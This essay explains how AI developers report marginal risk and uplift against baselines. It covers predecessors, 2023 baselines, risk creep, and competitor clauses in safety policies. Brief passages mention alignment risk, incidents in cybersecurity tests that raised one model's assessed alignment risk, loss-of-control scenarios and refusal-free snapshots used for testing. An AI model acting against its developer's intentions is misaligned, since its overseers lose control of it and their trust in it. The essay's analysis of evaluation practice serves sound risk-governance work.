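# Reporting the Marginal Risk and Uplift of a New AI Model Against Its Predecessors

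## What it means to compare a new model with its predecessors

Developers of large AI models test each new model before release and publish some of the results, often as comparisons. They may claim, for example, that the model writes better code than the last one, or that it gives a would-be attacker little help beyond what existing models offer. Most of these claims rely on the concepts of marginal risk and uplift. Marginal risk is the harm a new model adds to what the world would face without it. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Both are differences, so neither can be calculated without specifying a baseline.

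A new model seldom has one obvious predecessor. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Opus 5 follows Opus 4.8 by name, but judging by release date and capability, the more informative comparison is probably with Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and states that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Reading only one of these statements would give a rather different impression of the release than reading both.

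### What a developer publishes, and what depends on it

The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to report its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons and hacking to performance at office work. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, and each system card compares the new model against the latest report, explaining whether the model changes that report's assessment.

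Developers use these assessments to decide whether to release a new model, with which safeguards, and to whom. Anthropic's releases since June show how closely these decisions are connected. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could misuse the new model's hacking abilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. It therefore gave the general public Fable 5, whose safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. It gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) continues this arrangement, with an application process for organisations that want the less restricted version. The same model can therefore pose different levels of risk, depending on its safeguards and who uses it.

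The EU's AI Act now requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and state laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*).

Comparison also determines how much testing a model gets. Anthropic may skip the most laborious investigations, such as trials with human participants, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means judging how the model compares before running such a trial. If that judgement is wrong, the trial that might have corrected it never takes place.

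### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability roughly as a task that a system can perform and how well it performs it under specific conditions. Two of the conditions that matter are elicitation and the harness. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. The harness, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test.

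Small changes in test conditions can change which model scores higher. On Anthropic's original version of a virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated its version to support newer models' settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not treat these differences as meaningful, which seems right, but a chart of the results from either version alone would have shown one model ahead.

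A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot, is one saved version of a model, and several can share a name. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could help with biological weapons, Anthropic's experts mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot with the safeguards against harmful requests removed, because a model that refuses to answer appears less capable than it is.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines it as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. If p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω, and h(ω) is the harm that outcome does, then

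R = Σ p(ω) × h(ω),

summed over all the outcomes. Absolute risk is the value of R in a given state of the world. Marginal risk is the difference between two such values:

marginal risk = R(world with the new model) − R(baseline).

The baseline is the state of the world, or the set of tools, that the developer compares the new model against. As *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains, it may be unaided human performance, the technology of some earlier year, the developer's own last model or a competitor's.

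Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it, or than with another model. Unlike a benchmark score, which measures the model working alone, it measures how well people perform. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model, so that a difference between the groups reflects the model and not the people. Paskov and colleagues concede that the term is a little too positive, since not every such study finds that people do better with AI.

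### One example with two correct answers

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign people from one population to three groups and give them all the same task. In the group with internet search alone, 10% complete the task, compared with 30% in the group with the predecessor model and 40% in the group with the new model.

The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over search and 10 points over the predecessor. A government considering new defences needs the 30-point figure, which measures how much models up to and including this one have changed what ordinary people can do. The developer can use the 10-point figure to judge what this release changes, given that people can already use the predecessor.

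The same results look different again as ratios. The new model's success rate is four times that of search and a third higher than its predecessor's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Studies of weapons and hacking usually compare a model with the web. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a new model with other available models to assess what its release adds, but warns against routinely using that baseline.

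The 10-point figure assumes that the person in question could have used the predecessor. Suppose the developer had given the predecessor only to vetted organisations and now releases the new model to everyone. For a member of the public, the increase is from 10% to 40%, rather than from 30% to 40%.

If the 30% came from a trial last year and the 40% from one this year, some of the gain may come from the participants' extra year of practice with AI rather than from the new model. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about this effect in studies only six months apart.

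### Why a capability score is not yet a risk estimate

Completing the task in the trial harms nobody, so estimating risk from the trial requires more numbers. Suppose 200 people a year attempt an attack that includes this task as one step, and one in 20 of those who complete the step also meets every other requirement (money, materials, skill and avoiding detection). The expected number of successful attacks is then 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 a year with search alone, 3 with the predecessor and 4 with the new model.

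Now change the surroundings and leave the trial results as they are.

- If only one in 200 can manage the other steps, the figures fall to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The uplift is the same and the risk is a tenth of what it was.
- If the new model is so easy to get that 400 people try instead of 200, the expected number rises from 3 to 8, and most of the increase comes from access.
- If safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from using the new model, and those nine fall back on the predecessor, the overall success rate is 31% and the expected number is 3.1. The release adds a tenth of an attack a year where it would otherwise have added one.

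The last case is the difference between inherent risk, before safeguards are applied, and residual risk, after they are applied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts this distinction from older safety standards.

A common argument for working with marginal risk, made by Williams and colleagues, is that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, while a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. This is true of the ratio between the old and new risk, which doesn't depend on how many people try, provided the release does not change that number. If attacks rise from three to four a year when 200 people try, they would rise from 300 to 400 when 20,000 try. But the difference would be 100 extra attacks a year instead of one, so anyone who wants to express marginal risk as an amount of harm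 still has to estimate most of the things that make absolute risk hard to quantify.

Some researchers have tried to quantify the marginal risk of AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cybercrime into scenarios, each with a class of attacker, a target and a route of attack. In one scenario, criminals break into a small firm through its public-facing software and extort it. The paper estimates the risk first on the assumption that AI plays no significant part, and then again on the assumption that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the baseline estimates come from the historical frequency of such events, incident reports and the judgement of specialists. The results are only as good as these estimates, but each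 one is stated openly, so others can dispute it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies usually express the risk they will accept as a capability threshold, a level of performance that triggers particular safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that many company thresholds don't specify whether "capable of automating attacks" means in the hands of a novice or an expert.

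A score can also be a poor measure of the capability it stands for. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA suppliers' screening and assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one virus out of ten. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell.

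### Three claims that people run together

"This model is dangerous" is a claim about absolute risk. Supporting it requires an account of who could do what harm with the model, how likely that harm is with the actual safeguards in place, and how much harm is tolerable. A comparison with the predecessor can't provide this by itself, but it can help if someone has already assessed the predecessor. For example, Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated weaker models as having this ability, as a precaution, so it treats Mythos 5.1 the same way.

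The inference can also be used to reassure, but it is less reliable there because an assessment that depends on an earlier one can repeat its mistakes. In July Anthropic supported its assessment of Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). By September Anthropic had raised its assessment of that risk from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

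Saying that a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor is a claim about the difference in risk between them, so it can be true even if the new model is not very dangerous. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The comparison requires results for both models under the same conditions and has to account for each model's safeguards and access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against existing tools and models. Alaga and Chen (2025) found in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that developers also do not consistently name their baseline.

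Higher capability scores do not show that a new model provides more uplift than its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 beats Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's general capability tests, yet the biology experts who had probed both models for help with weapons rated the newer model's uplift as equal or lower. Worst-case test results are also hard to compare. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. If one model's true figure is at least 40 and another's is at least 30, either could be higher.

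Sample size is another obstacle. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, the invented trial's 30-point gain over search would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it would be a clear gain. The 10-point gain over the predecessor would have a margin of about 18 points, so the trial could not show that the new model helps more than its predecessor.

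To claim that a new model breaks with the trend, a report needs a series of earlier results and a forecast made from them. Two models are too few. Suppose that 12%, 18%, 24% and 30% of people completed the task with four earlier models, released at equal intervals. The forecast for the next model is 36%, and the new model's 40% is 4 points above it, well within the margin of error for a group of 55. If the earlier results had all been between 28% and 30%, the same 40% would look much more like a jump, though confirming it would still take a larger trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview made this kind of claim in April, when it reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores.

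Models can become dangerous through steady improvement, without any break from the trend. A sudden jump may also be harmless, for example if it is in reading charts. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of the company's own AI progress. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 has not reached this threshold and that the model's effect on the pace is in line with current trends. If the trend is upward, a long enough series of models that each follow it will reach the threshold.

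## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is R(world with the new model) − R(baseline), so it depends on which baseline the developer chooses. If a developer switches to a baseline world that is 2 points riskier, the model's marginal risk falls by 2 points, although the model has not changed. Two developers could therefore report very different figures for the same release and both be correct.

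### Five baselines and the questions they answer

In the invented trial above, 10% of people completed the task with internet search, 30% with the predecessor and 40% with the new model. Suppose the researchers add three more groups. Specialists working without AI complete the task 70% of the time. Ordinary participants succeed 35% of the time with the best model already available to the public, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and 38% of the time with a competitor's new model, which only vetted customers can get.

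| Baseline | Success rate | New model (40%) compared with it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists without AI | 70% | −30 points | Can people with the model do without scarce experts? |
| No modern AI | 10% | +30 points | How far have AI models, including this one, changed what people can do? |
| The developer's predecessor | 30% | +10 points | What has changed since the developer's last assessment? |
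| Best model already available | 35% | +5 points | What does this release add to what the public can already do? |
| A competitor's model | 38% | +2 points | Is this developer ahead of a particular rival? |

The comparison with specialists is negative, but that is not very reassuring. If only a few hundred people in the world have the relevant expertise, a model that gets millions of others more than halfway to the specialists' success rate could still matter a great deal.

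When a developer is catching up to its competitors, comparing its new model only with the predecessor overstates what the release adds to the world. In this example, the new model is 10 points above its predecessor, but the public could already use a model within 5 points of it. The developer with the strongest model on the market often avoids this problem because its predecessor is also the best available model. The competitor baseline matters mainly because some company policies let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model without them.

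*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no baseline in the ordinary sense. This risk did not exist before there were capable AI systems, so if the baseline is a world without modern AI, R(baseline) is zero and marginal risk equals absolute risk. A developer using that baseline still has to estimate the whole risk, though it can also compare the new model with its predecessor.

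A model's marginal risk can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users of an open-weight model can train it further and weaken its protections, so a comparison on release day does not show how much harm the model will eventually make possible.

### From open models to successive models

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through a dispute about openness. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) asked how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed models or earlier technology. They called this the critical question and found little evidence on it. About two months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure for answering this question.

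They were motivated partly by a dispute between researchers who were using different baselines. One study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied, also correctly, that the same information was already on the internet.

The procedure has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

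They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, because open models had made it much easier for amateurs to produce images of a particular person and plausible defences were hard to find. The judgement about software vulnerabilities is now dated. They had explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved, but by 2026 Anthropic was restricting its strongest models' hacking abilities to vetted users.

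Kapoor and colleagues also allowed for hypothetical baselines. To judge an open release, an analyst might compare it with offering the same model only through the developer's own servers. The analyst would then need a realistic estimate of how well the safeguards on those servers would work, since users can get around them too.

The US government took up the concept within months. In a 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from each of three sources: closed models, other technology (including smaller AI models), and open-weight models already in circulation. This amounts to using the highest baseline, which gives the smallest figure for marginal risk. NTIA said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It also noted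 that most research examines models that are already out, so proof that a release was dangerous may arrive only after the release.

In the dispute about openness, the main comparison was between two ways of releasing a model. Developers then applied the same subtraction to a series of models, each better than the last. This raised a new problem, because a baseline that includes the models already available changes every time someone releases another.

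Alaga and Chen distinguish two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and includes only, for example, the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that most enable the harm in question. Developers do not consistently say which baseline they use.

A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, shows how companies' baselines differed. Anthropic's policy at the time used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before counting safeguards. Microsoft considered what a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model made possible "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other advanced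 models. Amazon looked for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which leaves it unclear whether another company's chatbot counts as an existing tool. In the invented trial, Anthropic's rule would have given a figure of around 30 points, and Microsoft's would have given 5.

### The case for measuring a difference

Absolute risk would be more useful than any of these figures if anyone could measure it well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why it is so hard to measure. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement, which both do badly with very rare and very severe events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments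 have intelligence on how many malicious groups there are and what they can do, which a trial comparing two groups of participants does not require.

Another argument for using marginal risk is fairness. A rule based only on the absolute risk of open-weight models might restrict them more tightly than closed models or other technologies with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA gave this as its reason for assessing marginal risk.

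Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, limits on risk should usually refer to the increase, measured in absolute terms. They leave open whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'. It is also unclear whether to count models that competitors will probably release soon. If developers did count them, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

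### How small increases add up

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year in a world without modern AI. A developer tolerates an increase of up to 3 percentage points per release, measured against the world just before that release. It then releases ten models, each adding 2 points.

| After release | Annual risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the fixed baseline |
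|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 6 | 13% | 2 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 21% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every release passes the developer's test, but the annual risk has risen by 20 percentage points, from 1% to 21%. If the developer had measured the same 3-point limit from the fixed baseline, the second release would have failed. Even a 10-point limit would have stopped the sixth.

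The general rule is easy to derive. Write R₀ for the risk before the first release and Rₖ for the risk after release number k. Then

Rₙ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁).

If each release may increase risk by at most m, n releases may still increase it by n × m. With ten releases and a limit of 3 points, the policy permits a total rise of 30 points without any single decision looking reckless. A relative limit is worse because each increase enlarges the next one allowed. Ten successive rises of 20% multiply the original risk by about 6.2.

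The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the same danger a "boiling frog" scenario, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that people could come to accept progressively more dangerous models.

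A moving baseline can avoid this result if the tolerated increase in risk is zero and the comparisons are accurate. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas an open-weight model stays in circulation after its successor comes out. Small increases can also go undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* defines a "substantial" increase as one greater than detectable, so in practice the tolerance depends on the size of the study. The invented trial, with its margin of error of about 18 points, could miss ten successive 2-point rises in the success rate. Drug and device regulators know a similar problem, in which each product is slightly worse than the one before.

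Other industries control how risks add up by limiting the total. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of US rocket launches, which once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined later replaced them. The separate limits had also capped the total, because there were exactly three of them. With a limit on each AI release, total risk has no cap, because nobody fixes the number of releases in advance. Such a limit also doesn't cover a set period, unlike limits per flight-hour in aviation or per reactor-year in nuclear power. Many releases add little or no risk, but a per-release limit permits more total risk the more often a company releases models.

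The example assumes that each increase persists. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models give more uplift. If defences removed 1.5 points of risk between each release and the next, ten releases would leave the risk 5 points higher instead of 20. Adding up the ten published figures would then overstate the rise by a factor of four. It is better to measure the change from the fixed baseline directly.

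Adding up marginal risks can also give far too low a total. The essay *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept serves to justify unacceptable risks, and it sets out a case with three developers. Each has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. Everything depends on whether the first one built is safe. On these assumptions the chance of disaster is

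(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 ≈ 89%.

With only two of the developers, the risk would be (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 ≈ 86%. Each of the three can therefore correctly say that its own work adds about 3 points to the risk from the other two. These three figures sum to less than 9 points, but the total risk is 89 points higher than it would be with none of the developers. The probabilities are illustrative, but this pattern is realistic wherever several developers could each cause the same harm.

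### Fixing the baseline at 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a fixed baseline of this kind. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes it in the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model to do work, from design through to deployment, that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

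A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has access only to the best AI models as of 2023. Improvements in any company's models since then therefore count towards crossing the threshold. Without the footnote, a developer could argue that the team would not otherwise need a specialist, because it could use another company's model from last month. The threshold would then become harder to cross as the whole industry advanced.

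The threshold combines two of the baselines above, since it compares the model with human specialists and with the technology of an earlier year. For biology, at least, that year's technology is fairly close to a baseline with no AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, early studies found that people with 2023 chatbots obtained information relevant to biological weapons at similar rates to people with only the internet.

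The commitment is weaker than it may sound, because the footnote offers 2023 only as an example to guide interpretation and does not quite bind the company. The neighbouring threshold for non-novel weapons, which covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, has no baseline year. Anthropic does undertake to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each threat, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. But the policy uses the phrase "marginal risk analysis" only for the argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems look relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The baseline in that argument is post-AI, so someone who has read Kapoor and colleagues could easily misunderstand the phrase.

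### What a fixed baseline costs

The Frontier Model Forum has two main objections to a standard that never changes. Such a standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, so it may be unsustainable without industry-wide standards. It also ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. The first objection is about what a developer should do once it knows the risk, and is not really a reason to avoid measuring it, while the second concerns what the measurement means.

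Suppose that the annual risk of some attack was 1% in 2023 and is 3% now, and that cheaper laboratory equipment would have raised it to 1.5% even without any new AI models. The risk is now 2 percentage points higher than it was in 2023, but 1.5 points higher than it would be today without those models. Only the second figure isolates the effect of AI, but it relies on an estimate of the risk in a world that does not exist, and that world becomes harder to imagine accurately each year.

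This distinction matters in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The part of the threshold that concerns speed requires AI progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year and would have slowed to 4 by now because the remaining problems are harder, but AI has kept it at 10. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than in the past. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that such a case would not cross the threshold, because a steady rate may well stay steady and the company wants to detect the start of an acceleration. This seems reasonable for that purpose, but the comparison with 4 would be the right one for someone who wanted to know how much AI now contributes to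 research.

In trials with people, researchers can forbid a control group to use AI during the study, but they can't remove what the participants have already learnt from it, and many search engines now display AI-written answers above the ordinary results. Such a control group may do better than one in 2023 would have, which would make the new model's uplift look smaller. Or it may do worse, if people have lost the habit of working through hard problems unaided, which would make the uplift look larger. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

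Giving the control group the best models of 2023 avoids some of this, if those models still exist. Kapoor and colleagues complained in 2024 that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier research hard to reproduce. Open-weight models from 2023 remain available to anyone who kept a copy, but they were not the best models of that year. A developer that wants to use 2023 as a baseline in 2028 therefore has to preserve the old models, or at least detailed results from trials that used them.

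### Which two baselines to report

The most informative pair of baselines is probably a fixed one without modern AI and the best model that the same people can already use. In the invented trial, the new model's uplift is 30 points over the first and 5 points over the second, so earlier models had already contributed 25 points. The 30-point figure is the one to use for planning defences, and the 5-point figure is the one for judging this release. If a later model scored 30 and 25, the total uplift would be the same, but the new release would be responsible for most of it.

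The predecessor is a good substitute for the best available model when the developer leads the field and its users could already get the predecessor. It is also easier to test, since the developer controls both models. For a developer behind the leaders, the predecessor is still worth testing to check the developer's last assessment, but it shouldn't be used as a measure of what the public can already do.

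The two comparisons can happen at different intervals. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. The comparison with available models fits in the system card. The slower and more expensive comparison with the fixed baseline fits in the risk report, along with a limit, set by the company beforehand, on the total increase over that baseline. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation requires someone to keep making the fixed comparison. Outsiders can often compare a new public model with other public models after its release, but they can't recreate a control group from 2023.

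## The argument that a model adds little because similar models exist

A developer that takes the best available model as its baseline can often argue that its own release hardly matters. The argument has three premises:

1. People can already use a comparable model.
2. That model's safeguards are no stronger than the ones the developer plans for its own.
3. Anyone who would misuse the developer's model can use the other one instead.

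The developer concludes that releasing its model, or relaxing the safeguards on a model it has already released, adds little risk.

The earlier attack example, in which 200 people try each year and four succeed with the new model's help, shows why this argument is appealing. If a rival's unprotected model is just as good and all 200 people can use it, there will be four attacks a year whatever the developer does. Strict safeguards would cost money and turn away some honest users without preventing any of these attacks.

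OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, contains a version of this argument. If a rival releases a model without comparable safeguards, the baseline risk could rise, limiting how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Williams and colleagues record a similar argument in Anthropic's 2025 policy, that Anthropic would add little to the risk once another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

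Anthropic makes a more ambitious case in its current policy, arguing that holding back alone could leave the world less safe. If a careful developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The case also depends on the premise that a careful developer at the frontier does more good than it does harm by adding to the competition, and counting attacks can't settle whether that is true.

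In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund largely accept that this collective-action problem is real. They add that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

### What company policies allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account in some way. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and Google DeepMind has updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The last three rows describe policies as they stood in October 2025.

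| Company | Policy date | How another developer's model can affect decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by its small share of the total risk, with extra disclosure and, in some cases, extra approval. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival's equally dangerous model lacks comparable ones. It must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
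| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the marginal risk of misuse from its own release likely to be low. |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. |
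| Amazon | February 2025 | Amazon looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

In 2023, Anthropic's clause let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

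Until version 3.0 in February 2026, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from a high level of future protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. Williams and Freund think that keeping both the promise and the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

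Under the current version of its policy, if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must report several things. These are how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, can approve it without them.

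The approval rule's weak point is its trigger. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough, also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so probably has a large say in what counts as a major role. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would prefer to require approval from the board and the trust for any substantial increase in capabilities.

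Mowshowitz also points out a gap in Anthropic's commitments about competitors. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, and that if its competitors all have strong safety measures, it will match them. It makes no specific promise for the case Mowshowitz considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker measures. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover.

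If every company adopted OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival, two companies could not take turns citing each other to justify ever weaker safeguards. They could still weaken their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI wrote the clause when none of its models had "Critical" capability, the highest level in its framework, and it expected to revise the framework before one did. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out in August that its upcoming model Astra had that level of hacking ability, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

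A company can limit the damage from a bad comparison by first measuring danger against a fixed baseline and considering competitors' models only when it decides what to do. Google DeepMind does roughly this for misuse. It defines dangerous capabilities relative to a world without generative AI, then considers other companies' models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations in California and the EU, uses a similar fixed baseline for one threshold. It compares the help a model gives novices in making known biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from the tools of 2021.

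Meta's rule makes comparison with other models part of the threshold. If two companies used this rule, and each had a model that could enable the same catastrophe, neither model would reach the threshold, because either one could enable the catastrophe without the other.

### Measuring someone else's model

To establish the first two premises, a developer has to assess a model it did not build. Assessing even its own models is hard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a rival's model may have to rely entirely on published scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

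Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some of them confidential, that outsiders may not be able to detect all of them from a model's behaviour, and that different techniques can give equal protection. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. Direct cooperation between companies would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already collaborated on evaluations.

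Whether two models are comparable also depends on the task. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. The evaluation found that Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the leading closed models at the time, on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A company could not have used Kimi 2.5 to justify relaxing the safeguards that stop people from using its own model to find vulnerabilities, even though the models were close on the structured tasks.

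Overestimating a rival's capabilities and underestimating its safeguards both make the argument look stronger than it is, and commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. Even unbiased mistakes would tend to weaken safeguards when there are several developers. If five companies each estimate how strong a rival's safeguards are, the company with the lowest estimate is likely to relax its own first. The other four can then cite its weakly protected model when they make the same argument.

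### Whether attackers would switch

The third premise holds only if attackers know that the other model can help them and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. Attackers may prefer a famous model to a lesser-known one with weaker safeguards, and moving from a company's chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing power and technical skill.

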